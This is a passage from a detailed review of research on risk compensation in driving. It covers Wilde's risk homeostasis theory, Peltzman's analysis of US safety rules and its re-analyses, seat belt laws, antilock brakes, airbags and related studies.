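Drivers would find it hard to detect every change in risk. If a driver crashes once every ten years on average, a device that prevents one crash in five would stretch the average interval to twelve and a half years, and the driver would need several lifetimes to notice. Drivers might learn something from near misses, which are more frequent. Wilde's loop also relies on the accidents of the whole population, but few drivers study the statistics.

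Wilde uses the thermostat to answer this too, arguing that a poor thermometer needn't change the average temperature. That works if the thermometer is slow or erratic, but not if it never registers the change. Evans knew of no case in which an invisible safety improvement had measurably changed driving. Wilde could class drivers' failure to respond as consistent overestimation of risk, the exception he allows. But then hidden protection can permanently reduce accidents without any change in the target.

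People may be trying to avoid feeling any risk, rather than to keep it at a target level. Evans describes the zero-risk theory of the Finnish psychologists Näätänen and Summala, in which a driver approaching a bend estimates the fastest possible speed and stays far enough below it to feel safe. Better tyres raise that estimate, so the driver goes faster without wanting any particular amount of danger. Each bend taken safely also encourages the driver to go slightly faster next time. Summala therefore recommends enforced speed limits, because finding the safe speed by trial and error is too dangerous.

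### Tests in driving simulators

Hoyes and colleagues tested whether drivers compensate for added danger. Seventy people each drove a simulator under two conditions. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 mph in the first and 30 to 40 mph in the second, and oncoming traffic moved at the same speed in both. Faster cars take longer to overtake, so the team treated the second condition as riskier. Drivers who did not change their behavior should have had more collisions in the second condition.

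Within ten minutes of driving, they had significantly fewer collisions with other vehicles and made fewer risky overtakes, defined as pulling out when they could already see an oncoming car. But they drove faster and closer to the car in front, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The team considered this the clearest support so far for risk homeostasis. However, a set point predicts the same number of collisions, not fewer. Wilde's theory allows people to overshoot at first, so the team admits that the theory predicts only that "in the short term anything can happen". A simpler explanation is that a driver stuck behind a faster car has less reason to overtake it. The team argues that people still want to overtake at these speeds, and reports that both participants in a pilot study found the second condition more hazardous.

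In *What determines drivers' speed?*, Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018) looked for the quantity that drivers hold constant. A 1960s experiment by a researcher named Taylor had influenced Wilde. Taylor had twelve people drive around London and measured their skin response, the electrical change that comes with sweating and tension. The response averaged about the same on fast and slow roads, which suggested that drivers choose their speed to keep felt risk constant. Taylor admitted that it might also have stayed constant because it was unrelated to the risk of driving.

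Melman and colleagues therefore required any such quantity to stay constant when drivers choose their speed and to change with the difficulty of the task when they can't. In a simulator, 24 people drove a car 1.8 metres wide on lanes from 2.0 to 3.6 metres wide, with cones along the edges. Each person drove once at a speed they chose, once at a fixed 90 km/h and once at a fixed 130 km/h. The team compared skin response, reported effort, the number of steering reversals and time to line crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver held the wheel still. The table gives the averages for the narrowest lane and then the widest.

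| Measure | Own speed | Fixed 90 km/h | Fixed 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 92 → 148 | 90 | 130 |
| Skin response (microsiemens) | 7.4 → 7.7 | 7.9 → 7.8 | 7.6 → 7.4 |
| Reported effort (0 to 10) | 7.0 → 2.3 | 6.7 → 0.9 | 7.8 → 1.4 |
| Time to line crossing (seconds) | 1.24 → 2.96 | 1.15 → 4.88 | 0.65 → 3.53 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.79 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.93 → 0.50 |

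Skin response hardly changed under any condition, even when people had to drive at 130 km/h with ten centimetres to spare on each side. As Taylor had feared, its constancy when drivers chose their own speed is therefore no evidence that they were regulating it. Effort and time to line crossing were sensitive to lane width, but drivers didn't hold them constant.

By a rough estimate, the drivers used up a little over half of the extra margin. At a fixed 90 km/h, the widest lane gave them 3.7 seconds more than the narrowest. When they chose their own speed, starting from about 92 km/h, they kept 1.7 of those seconds. They could have used up more, since they averaged 148 km/h on the widest lane in a car that could reach 210.

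Steering reversals came closest to what the team was looking for. On the three wider lanes, drivers choosing their own speed made between 0.61 and 0.63 reversals per second, although their average speed rose from 124 to 148 km/h. Perhaps drivers speed up until steering keeps them about as busy as they like. But these drivers were in a simulator, where they couldn't be hurt, so drivers on real roads might still regulate the risk they feel.

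### Perceived risk and face masks

Aranguren and colleagues measured perceived risk directly in their mask experiments on the streets of Paris. An interviewer asked pedestrians who had met a tester how likely they were to have caught Covid from the tester if the tester had it. About a quarter of the pedestrians answered. Those who had met a masked tester were 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to consider the risk low, and people who saw less risk because of the mask stood 4 to 15 centimetres closer to the tester.

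In virtual reality, masks lowered the perceived chance of infection by 36 to 51%. The participants whose perceived risk fell most also reduced their distance the most. Where a mask did not change perceived risk, the researchers predicted no detectable change in distance.

The team took this as support for risk homeostasis. The result does show that people came closer because they felt safer, but the economic theory predicts that too. Risk homeostasis differs in predicting that perceived risk will return to its old level. In Paris, people rated the risk after they had chosen where to stand, and they still thought it lower with a mask. The virtual-reality participants also rated the risk at distances they had already chosen. If they had been holding perceived risk constant, they would have kept moving closer until the mask made no difference to their ratings.

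Wilde could reply that manners limit how close strangers stand, and that people used up the rest of the protection by taking more risks elsewhere, perhaps meeting more friends. Researchers would have to follow people through the rest of their day to test that.

Not all drivers seem to adjust to added safety. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used Israeli police records and found that drivers with certain safety systems had more speeding tickets, but only if they also had parking tickets. This suggests that people prone to violations adapt more, although the type of driver who buys such systems could also explain some of the pattern.

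Koornstra's *System theory and individual risk* (1991) replaced Wilde's set point with a range. Drivers like some excitement and dislike fear, and they don't bother to adjust while the risk stays within a band between the two. Suppose a driver is used to a risk of 3 and is indifferent to anything from 2 to 4. If a measure lowers the risk to 2.5, the driver doesn't adjust, so the offset is 0. If it lowers the risk to 1, the driver takes enough extra risk to get back to 2, which cancels half the reduction, so the offset is 0.5. Over time the driver gets used to the lower level and the whole band moves down, so successive measures gradually reduce casualties.

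A movable band of risk fits partial offsets and the long fall in death rates much better than a fixed target does. But the band is no easier to measure than Wilde's target, and because it can move, the theory can fit even more results after the fact.

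## Seat belts and the first car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars. Henderson's post for Econlib lists the main ones: seat belts for every occupant, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windscreen that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. All but the brakes protect people during a crash rather than preventing one. Engineers' studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In his 1975 paper Peltzman asked whether the rules had saved that many people.

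### Peltzman's projection

Peltzman fitted an equation relating death rates before regulation to economic conditions and other variables, then projected it into the years of regulation. The projection represented the death rate without the rules, so any gap between it and the actual rate would be the effect of the rules. According to the interview in Chicago Booth Review, his research assistant made the estimate and couldn't find any benefit.

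The engineers' figure implies that for every 100 people who died on the roads under the rules, 120 would have died without the rules. Peltzman's projection implies about 100, which is an offset of roughly 1. Within that total, fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than he had projected, and there were more non-fatal accidents. He thought this was to be expected if drivers respond rationally to protection, since pedestrians had gained none.

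The result he put forward "most confidently", in a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The summary of his monograph from later that year is more cautious. It describes the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers, which could be true even if the offset were well below 1.

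A full offset would also be odd in this case, because Peltzman's theory predicts a response only to protection that people know they have. Few Americans wore the belts that the rules put in their cars. Even in 1985 only 19% did, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Much of the protection therefore came from features such as steering columns and padding, which drivers can easily forget.

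### Why a projected baseline is fragile

H. C. Joksch attacked the projection itself in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which also contains Peltzman's reply. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them so unstable that he considered them useless for prediction. Some variables seemed arbitrary to him, some were correlated with each other, and important ones were missing. For important factors, Peltzman's comparisons between places also disagreed with his results over time.

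The projection matters so much because the effect in dispute is fairly small. Suppose the engineers are right, the rules reduce deaths from 120 to 100, and nobody changes their driving, so the true offset is 0. The table shows the offset that a researcher would calculate from different projections.

| Error in the projection | Projected deaths without the rules | Deaths the engineers would then expect | Actual deaths | Calculated offset |
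|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 132 | 110 | 100 | −0.45 |
| none | 120 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5% too low | 114 | 95 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 10% too low | 108 | 90 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 17% too low | 100 | 83 | 100 | 1 |

An error of 17% is easy to make. According to Maheshri and Winston, the American death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, so it was falling long before the rules and kept falling long after. If the rate would have fallen by 2% a year without regulation, but the equation puts the fall at 4%, the projection is 15% too low after eight years. That error is nearly large enough to make it look as if the rules' benefit was fully offset when none of it was.

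### The re-analyses

Robertson kept Peltzman's model but changed its inputs. He argued that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been separate and had used poor proxies for some variables. For example, Peltzman treated motorcyclists as people endangered by riskier car drivers, but motorcyclist deaths also rise when more people take up motorcycling. After accounting for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removing the proxies, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

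Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, tested how far Peltzman's result depended on his choice of model. They found that reasonable changes to the model altered the result considerably, and in their own analysis they found that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, published new time-series estimates. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the safety benefit of the engineering changes appeared to be much larger.

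Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no sign of an offset. The model had therefore given an offset of about 1 with one set of data and about 0 with another. Garbacz later published several studies in which wearing belts appeared to have no effect on road deaths or even to increase them.

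In *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) combined ideas from economics and research on cognition in a broader model of how drivers respond, to make the assumptions of earlier studies explicit. But their estimates were imprecise, and a better model can do little to overcome the limits of a short series of national death rates in which many things change at once.

Winston and colleagues note that most tests of this kind relied on aggregate data and found some offsetting. The re-analyses are consistent with a partial offset but give little reason to believe in a complete one. Peltzman no longer defends his estimate very hard. In 2016 he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it.

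### Belt laws in the American states

Belt laws offer a better test than the rules of the 1960s, because the American states adopted them at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and by the late 1990s only New Hampshire had no general law. Researchers can compare states that have just passed a law with states that haven't yet, instead of projecting a trend.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, did this for all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997. They also had figures for how many people wore belts, mostly from observers who counted at junctions. This was important because drivers should respond to wearing a belt, not to the existence of a law. They tested for risk compensation by looking at what happened to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a belt in a car can affect them only by changing how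 the driver drives.

A simple comparison links higher belt use to more deaths, partly because people buckle up when the roads are dangerous. To address this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. They then counted only the changes in belt use caused by belt laws, assuming that the timing of a law depended on politics and not on recent deaths. They tested for a link between earlier trends in deaths and the passing of a law, and found none.

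The table gives the change in deaths per mile driven for each 1% rise in belt use.

| Comparison | Car occupants | Non-occupants |
|---|---|---|
| All states and years together | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Each state with itself | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Only changes in use that came from laws | −0.13% | −0.04% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The apparent harm to non-occupants disappears when each state is compared with itself over time. The top row looks like strong support for Peltzman only because it does not make this comparison, and Cohen and Einav think Garbacz's later results came from comparisons with the same flaw.

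In another version of the analysis, each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 occupants a year and was associated with about 18 more deaths among non-occupants, with a margin of error from roughly 18 fewer to 54 more. This rules out anything close to a full offset through deaths outside the car, but those deaths could still cancel a third of the gain. Cohen and Einav also looked at the number of accidents in 17 states over six years and again found no significant effect. They put less weight on this result because the police record only some accidents.

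Some states have primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt. Others have secondary enforcement, which lets police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. In one version of the analysis, non-occupant deaths were about 8% higher after a state adopted a primary law, contrary to the other results. The increase disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav did not explain it.

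The federal government estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, much more than Cohen and Einav's estimate of about 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the difference to the government's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from the use that observers record at junctions. This explanation does not involve an offset, but it again puts the engineering effect of belts in doubt.

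### Observing drivers directly

Deaths are an indirect measure of how people drive. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, complained that nearly all earlier studies had inferred riskier driving either from smaller safety gains than expected or from harm to people outside the car, both of which can have other causes.

Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed driving directly. After Newfoundland passed a belt law, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 16% to 77%. Belt use didn't change in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Relative to Nova Scotia's drivers, Newfoundland's drove much as they had before, except that they became slower on four-lane expressways.

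Belt use rose so much that even a modest response should have been visible. If every newly belted driver had gone 2 km/h faster, the provincial average would have risen by about 1.2 km/h. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" in explaining what happens to deaths after such laws. That conclusion is broad for a study of one province, and they would have missed a change that took many years. Still, the study is some of the most direct evidence on belts, and it is evidence against a sizeable offset.

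Experiments in which the same person drives with and without a belt have given Peltzman more support. In 1988 Streff and Geller had 56 people drive a go-kart around an oval track in two sets of laps, and half of them either put on or took off a belt between sets. In the first set, people with belts drove no faster than people without. But those who then put a belt on sped up more than those who had worn one throughout. Janssen later found that people who did not normally wear a belt drove an instrumented car somewhat faster on Dutch roads when they wore one.

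Perhaps people respond to the change from having no belt to wearing one. Someone who has just done fifteen laps without a belt notices having one, while someone who has buckled up every morning for ten years probably doesn't. A go-kart track also involves little danger and no one else's car. Maheshri and Winston object to controlled tests in general, arguing that drivers who face no real risk have no reason to make the trade-off Peltzman described. The Dutch result is harder to dismiss this way, but Newfoundland's drivers had also just started wearing belts, and they didn't speed up.

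### John Adams's case against belt laws

The most persistent critic of belt laws has been the geographer John Adams, of University College London. In *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (Adams, 1982), he compared countries that together had over 80% of the world's cars. Road deaths fell in most of them after the 1973 oil crisis, and fell further in the countries without belt laws. He proposed that protecting people in cars from the consequences of bad driving encourages bad driving.

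Adams's comparison has a similar weakness to Peltzman's projection. Countries responded to the oil crisis in different ways, and a country that cut its speed limits or bought much less petrol would have had fewer deaths with or without a belt law. But Adams recounts in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report* that J. E. Isles, whom Britain's Department of Transport commissioned to critique his work, came to a similar conclusion. Isles looked at eight European countries with belt laws and found no detectable change in death rates. The report was ready in April 1981, three months before Parliament voted for a British law, but the department did not publish it. *New Scientist* revealed its existence in 1985.

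The British law took effect in 1983. The department evaluated its first 23 months, drawing on independent work by two statisticians from the London School of Economics. According to Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle*, the evaluation found large reductions in deaths and serious injuries and recommended keeping the law.

Adams has two main objections, set out in posts on his website under the heading *Seat belts*. One is that police began using a new kind of breath test in the same year, and almost all of the fall in driver deaths was among drivers who had been drinking. It would be strange for belts to save only drunk people, so the breath tests probably caused much of the fall.

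The other objection is that pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose relative to car occupant deaths. The ratio was 0.81 in 1982 and 1.00 in 1983, and it did not drop below 0.81 again until 1989. Adams considers this jump what risk compensation would produce. But effective seat belts would also produce it, because if occupant deaths fell by 19% and pedestrian and cyclist deaths didn't change, the ratio would go from 0.81 to 1.00.

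The number of pedestrians and cyclists killed is better evidence than the ratio, and it rose. Breath tests can't explain the increase, since fewer drunk drivers should mean fewer pedestrian deaths. In a 2008 reply to Adams in the magazine *Significance*, his opponents Richard Allsop and colleagues agreed that the best estimates show extra deaths among vulnerable road users, but they put the net saving in the law's first year at 164 lives.

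That is far below what the law's supporters had promised. In 1979 the transport secretary told Parliament that compulsion could save up to 1,000 lives a year. Adams recalls in *Myth Inflation* that the department was claiming 200 a year by 1985. Later claims rose again, to 60,000 lives over 25 years. Adams is right to reject these as a measure of the law, because the calculation behind them counts everyone whom a belt saves in a crash, including people who would have worn one anyway, and leaves out any change in driving.

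A saving of 164 means an offset of 0.84 if the promised 1,000 was a fair estimate of the engineering effect, or 0.59 if the true effect was 400. Either way, the British figures suggest a larger offset than the American ones. But they come from one law in one year, and again depend on a projection of what would have happened without the law.

Allsop and colleagues defended the law even though it led to the deaths of some pedestrians and cyclists. They argued that many safety measures shift some risk between groups, and that rejecting them all would rule out many good ones. In his reply later that year, *Seat Belts* (2008), Adams observed that the debate had moved from whether people compensate to whether they do so partly, completely or more than completely. He argued that even if belt laws save more people than they kill, they save people in cars while killing pedestrians and cyclists, who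 are more vulnerable and often poorer. In a later open letter, he compared this to killing healthy people at random for their organs.

Adams also claims that cost-benefit analysis requires a change to leave nobody worse off. In practice, analysts usually require only that the winners gain more than the losers lose. His complaint about fairness doesn't depend on that claim, and it would hold even if riskier driving offset only a small part of the benefit of seat belts, as long as some pedestrians die because drivers feel safer.

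### Lives saved and the offset that remains

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019, adding 22 years of data during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer statistical method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and to grow over time.

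Primary laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5 to 9%. If every state went from no law to a primary one, that would save about 1,750 to 3,150 lives a year, assuming about 35,000 such deaths a year, as in the period Cohen and Einav studied. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which was close to zero with the newer method.

Wilde's theory predicts that such gains fade as drivers adjust. In these data the gains grew, from about 4% in the first year of a primary law to about 8% after four years or more. Rising belt use could have hidden some adjustment, but the death rate shows no sign of returning to its old level.

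Anderson and colleagues found no effect on non-occupants in their main results. The puzzling 8% increase was no longer significant once they included the later years. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more non-occupant deaths after a state moved from secondary to primary enforcement, as risk compensation would predict.

Maheshri and Winston think the offset is much larger than this suggests. Crash tests and studies of people in crashes indicate that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of belt laws find reductions of around 10% or less. They think the estimates differ because crash-based methods ignore both changes in driving and the differences between people who wear belts and people who don't.

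Most of the contrast arises simply because the higher figures are for a person who puts on a belt, while the lower ones are for a law that persuades some people to do so. Cohen and Einav found that belt use averaged 31% before a law and that a primary law raised it by about 22 points. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, that rise should reduce occupant deaths by 11.5%. Deaths actually fell by 5 to 9%, a shortfall equivalent to an offset of 0.2 to 0.6. If a belt cuts the risk by only 40%, the range is 0.1 to 0.5.

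Changed driving and selection may each account for some of this shortfall. The drivers who take the most risks are the least likely to obey a belt law, so a law mostly persuades people who were already less likely to crash. Observers also count belts in daylight on weekdays, when drivers may be more likely to wear them than on a Saturday night.

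## Antilock brakes and other protection that drivers can feel

Unlike seat belts, antilock brakes change how a car handles. When a driver with ordinary brakes stamps on the pedal on a wet road, the wheels may lock, or stop turning while the car keeps sliding. A car with locked front wheels goes straight ahead no matter how the driver turns the steering wheel. Antilock brakes ease and reapply the pressure many times a second. This keeps the wheels turning, so the driver can still steer, and on most surfaces the car also stops sooner.

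Drivers can use this improvement to go faster or to follow the car in front more closely. If the braking distance falls from 50 metres to 40, for example, a driver can go 12% faster and still stop in 50. According to Vrolix, Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that people would respond more to this kind of protection than to seat belts. Devices that make a crash less likely often give the driver immediate feedback, while devices that protect people during a crash usually give none until the crash happens.

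### The Munich taxis

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested how drivers responded to antilock brakes on the streets of Munich. Following Wilde's theory, they hypothesized that antilock brakes don't change how much risk people accept, so less careful driving should cancel the benefit. When the project started, few cars had antilock brakes, though the brakes had done well in tests.

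The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. The cars were otherwise identical, so a difference between the groups couldn't be due to the choice of driver or car. The researchers counted accidents from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they studied how the drivers drove, using accelerometers in the cars and observers whose purpose the drivers didn't know, and asked about drivers' attitudes.

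Taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than taxis without them, but the difference was small enough to be chance. According to Vrolix, their drivers went faster, turned more sharply in bends, kept to their lanes less accurately and drove with a shorter view of the road ahead. They also braked extremely hard more often and caused more traffic conflicts, which are situations in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of records from the same company, the two groups had similar numbers of accidents, but the antilock taxis had more on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

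This is strong evidence that antilock brakes changed how these people drove. The hard braking is the weakest evidence, because a driver whose wheels don't lock can brake harder without having taken any extra risk beforehand. But that wouldn't explain the higher speeds or the poorer lane-keeping.

The accident counts are much less informative. An analysis of German crash records had predicted that antilock brakes in every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. If each group of taxis had 400 accidents, chance alone could make one group's total as much as 14% higher or lower than the other's, so the study could easily miss the whole engineering effect. Equal totals would fit an offset of 1, but also of 0 or 2. The team also observed the driving at least two years after the accidents in its main count, so the study can't show that the changes in driving caused those accidents.

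Taxi drivers are also unusual. They are on the road all day, so they soon learn what their brakes can do, and they can earn more by finishing a trip sooner. Someone who drives to the shops twice a week has less to gain from a faster trip and may never feel the antilock system engage.

### Ordinary drivers

Sagberg and colleagues found a similar response in another study of taxis, which they filmed on the road between Oslo and its airport in the 1990s. Vrolix gives the average gap to the vehicle in front as 2.2 seconds for taxis with antilock brakes and 2.8 seconds for those without. At 80 km/h, the difference is 13 metres. But this study compared drivers in the cars they already had, and bolder drivers may have been more likely to have antilock brakes.

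Smiley and Rochford tested drivers on a closed course in Canada. Forty people drove with antilock brakes after hearing about their benefits, and half of them also practised emergency stops for 30 minutes. Another 40 drove with ordinary brakes. The people who had practised with antilock brakes drove faster, on both wet and dry roads. People may therefore drive faster after a lesson on how good their brakes are, but most car owners never have such a lesson.

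The US road safety agency, NHTSA, tested whether the same thing happened on public roads. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent cars to 12 people in Ohio for two months each. The antilock brakes worked for only one of the two months. The researchers told the drivers that the study was a test of equipment for recording normal driving, and didn't say it was about brakes. Instruments in the cars recorded speed, acceleration, steering, lane changes and the gap to the car in front. None of these differed significantly between the two months.

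The same instruments detected differences between younger and older drivers, so they would probably have revealed a large response to the brakes. With 12 people, a small response could have gone unnoticed. In an earlier study the agency had measured the speed of passing cars at several places in Ohio and used their number plates to find out which had antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but not significantly so. Mazzae and colleagues conclude from such results that the brakes don't affect how people drive. There is some reason for doubt because the differences were all in the same direction, but newer cars also went faster, which could explain them.

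Most drivers don't respond, perhaps because they know so little about their brakes. In the agency's national telephone survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had antilock brakes, and many didn't know what the brakes did. But a few owners thought they could follow other cars more closely.

Even in an emergency, a driver may not feel antilock brakes working. In another of the agency's experiments, researchers suddenly moved a polystyrene model of a car into a driver's path. On a dry track, only 32% of drivers braked hard enough to activate the system, compared with 97% on a wet one. A commuter in a dry climate may therefore hardly notice protection that a Munich taxi driver feels every week.

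### What crash records show

In American crash records, some types of crash became less common with antilock brakes and others became more common. In an early analysis for NHTSA, Charles Kahane found that the brakes reduced fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, but that fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28%, which cancelled the gain. Among non-fatal crashes, the same type of collision fell by 14% and run-off-road crashes rose by 19%.

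Antilock brakes can increase some kinds of crashes even if no one takes more risk. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads a car with antilock brakes was 32% less likely to hit the car in front, but the car behind was 30% more likely to hit it. A car that stops quickly gives a following driver with ordinary brakes less time to stop.

Crashes off the road could have a similar explanation. A driver who suddenly sees an obstacle may brake hard and steer sharply. If the wheels lock, the steering has little effect and the car slides straight on, but antilock brakes let the car follow the steering, which may take it off the road. The extra crashes would then not be risk compensation, because the driver does the same thing with either kind of brakes. NHTSA looked for this effect in a simulator and on test tracks. Drivers did sometimes steer too much, but they seldom left the road as a result.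 The agency also tested the brakes themselves and found that they systematically lengthened stopping distances only on loose gravel, by about 27%. It never found a clear cause for the extra crashes.

Crashes on dry roads are better evidence of riskier driving. Evans and Gerrish found that when both vehicles were moving, cars with antilock brakes were 23% (±15 points) more likely to hit the vehicle ahead. Better brakes shouldn't cause such crashes unless people drive faster or follow more closely, though the type of person who had these cars may also have affected the result.

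Farmer and colleagues reduced that problem by studying General Motors models that gained antilock brakes with no other design changes. Crashes that killed someone in the antilock car rose by 24%, while those that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles fell. This is the reverse of what Peltzman reported for the 1960s rules. Drivers who steer around pedestrians and hit trees would produce this pattern, whether or not they were speeding.

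The increase in deaths did not last. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, used much more data and found a net effect on fatal crashes close to zero, according to the summary quoted by Automotive Fleet. Fatal crashes off the road still increased, but collisions with pedestrians and collisions with other vehicles on wet roads decreased. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, which include pickups and vans. Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009) contrasts these results with earlier government studies, which had found that deaths rose.

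If antilock brakes should have prevented 10 to 15% of crashes, the range the German analysis predicted for severe ones, a 6% fall corresponds to an offset of 0.4 to 0.6. The offset for fatal crashes would be about 1. Both figures count the whole shortfall as risk compensation, including any crashes that happened because a panicking driver could still steer.

### Stability control and road lighting

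Electronic stability control builds on the same technology. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels if the car starts to skid sideways. NHTSA found that it reduced a car's chance of being in a fatal crash by 23%, and a light truck's by 20%. Fatal crashes that began with the vehicle rolling over fell by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks, and fatal impacts with fixed objects fell by nearly half.

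The large reductions were in crashes that stability control should prevent, whereas the total number of crashes that police recorded fell by only 5% for cars, which could be chance. Careful drivers may have been quicker to buy cars with stability control, but that can't easily explain this pattern, because careful drivers should have fewer crashes of most kinds.

No one can calculate the offset for stability control without a reliable estimate of its engineering effect. Drivers may well take some bends faster because of it, but they clearly did not use up all of the protection, perhaps because it gives them little to use up in normal driving. It doesn't shorten an ordinary stop, and many drivers will rarely come close enough to skidding to feel it work.

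Road lighting is much easier to notice. Assum and colleagues recorded the speeds of more than 270,000 vehicles on a Norwegian road before and after it got street lights. Vrolix reports that drivers went faster once the lights were on, on straight stretches and in bends. Drivers also reported being less alert and made larger steering corrections after drifting in their lane. But a review of many lighting schemes found that accidents causing injury in the dark fell by an average of 28%, and fatal ones by 64%. Those reductions already include the effects of any changes in driving, so visible protection can change how people drive and still make them much safer.

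### Airbags and the people who buy them

An airbag gives a driver no feedback in everyday use, so by Lund and O'Neill's argument it should have little effect on driving. Early insurance figures suggested that it did have an effect. Hoffer and Millner studied 21 car models that got airbags as standard in 1991 and found that, relative to other cars, injury claims rose for 16 of the models and collision damage claims rose for 18. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner later found that drivers of cars with airbags had started an unusually large share of the fatal crashes in Virginia, and concluded that people drove these cars more aggressively.

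But the models may have had different kinds of drivers before and after the change. Harless and Hoffer questioned the result because the data included rental cars. If rental companies bought more of the models with airbags, claims could have risen because more drivers were unfamiliar with the car, not because any driver had become more reckless.

In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) tried to separate who buys safety devices from how those people then drive. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records from 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 of the drivers changed to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

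The model consists of several equations estimated together. Two predict whether a driver's car has an airbag and whether it has antilock brakes. The others predict whether the driver has a collision or an injury accident, given factors such as the devices in the car, the length of the commute and the driver's age. The model allows for unobserved traits, such as caution, that could affect both the purchase of these devices and the chance of an accident.

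To tell the two effects apart, the study used two factors that should make people more likely to buy a device without separately affecting their accidents: insurance discounts for the devices and whether the driver had owned another vehicle with them. The second is questionable, because someone who keeps buying cars with airbags may also be a more careful driver.

People whom the researchers considered safety-conscious were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes. After allowing for this, neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to make quicker trips. On their account, a cautious driver may buy an airbag because it makes fast driving less dangerous, and end up about as safe as before.

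The data are too weak for that conclusion. The best estimate was that airbags reduced accidents with evident injuries by about 20%, but the standard error was 25 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. Winston and colleagues mention 20% as an early engineering estimate for injuries and 40% as an upper figure. Their own best estimate implies that drivers offset none of the expected benefit if the first figure is right, and half of it if the second is. They concede in a footnote that they can't rule out partial or complete offsetting. They can't rule out zero offsetting either, because the original sample had only 16 accidents with evident injuries or worse. They also didn't measure anyone's speed, and inferred that drivers made quicker trips from their failure to find an effect of airbags.

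### Warning systems and speeding tickets

Three newer systems give drivers very obvious feedback, using sounds and lights to warn them when they drift out of a lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* examined these systems using Israeli records for 2018, which covered 2.6 million cars and almost 133,000 speeding tickets. It found about 11 to 14% more tickets for car models with each system, after adjusting for the number of cars, the distance they travelled and the type of car.

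The association appeared only among models with parking tickets, and it was stronger the more tickets a model had. The researchers took parking tickets as a sign of a general tendency to break rules.

But the records are for car models, not individual drivers, so they can't show that the people who parked illegally were the ones who sped. The study also counted a model's total parking tickets, so a popular model could seem prone to violations because more cars of that model were on the road. Adjusting for the number of cars reduces this problem but may not remove it. Models with warning systems may also have been newer or more powerful, and the study adjusted for neither. A stronger test would follow the same drivers before and after they got a warning system.

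### Racing drivers

Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to take more risks when they are better protected. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, became more reckless as their cars became safer. Potter (2011) found a similar response in Formula One.

Officials and cameras watch every lap of a race, so racing data don't depend on which accidents people report to the police. But professional racers are probably more willing than most people to take risks, and cautious ones lose to their rivals. Their response is good evidence for Peltzman's mechanism but a poor guide to how much of a safety gain an ordinary commuter would offset by taking more risks.

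### Hedlund's four factors

Hedlund proposed four factors for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. Vrolix sets them out as follows:

1. Visibility: people don't compensate for a measure they don't notice.
2. Effect: they don't compensate if it changes neither what they can do nor how they feel.
3. Motivation: they don't compensate if they have no reason to act differently.
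4. Control: they don't compensate if someone else tightly controls what they do.

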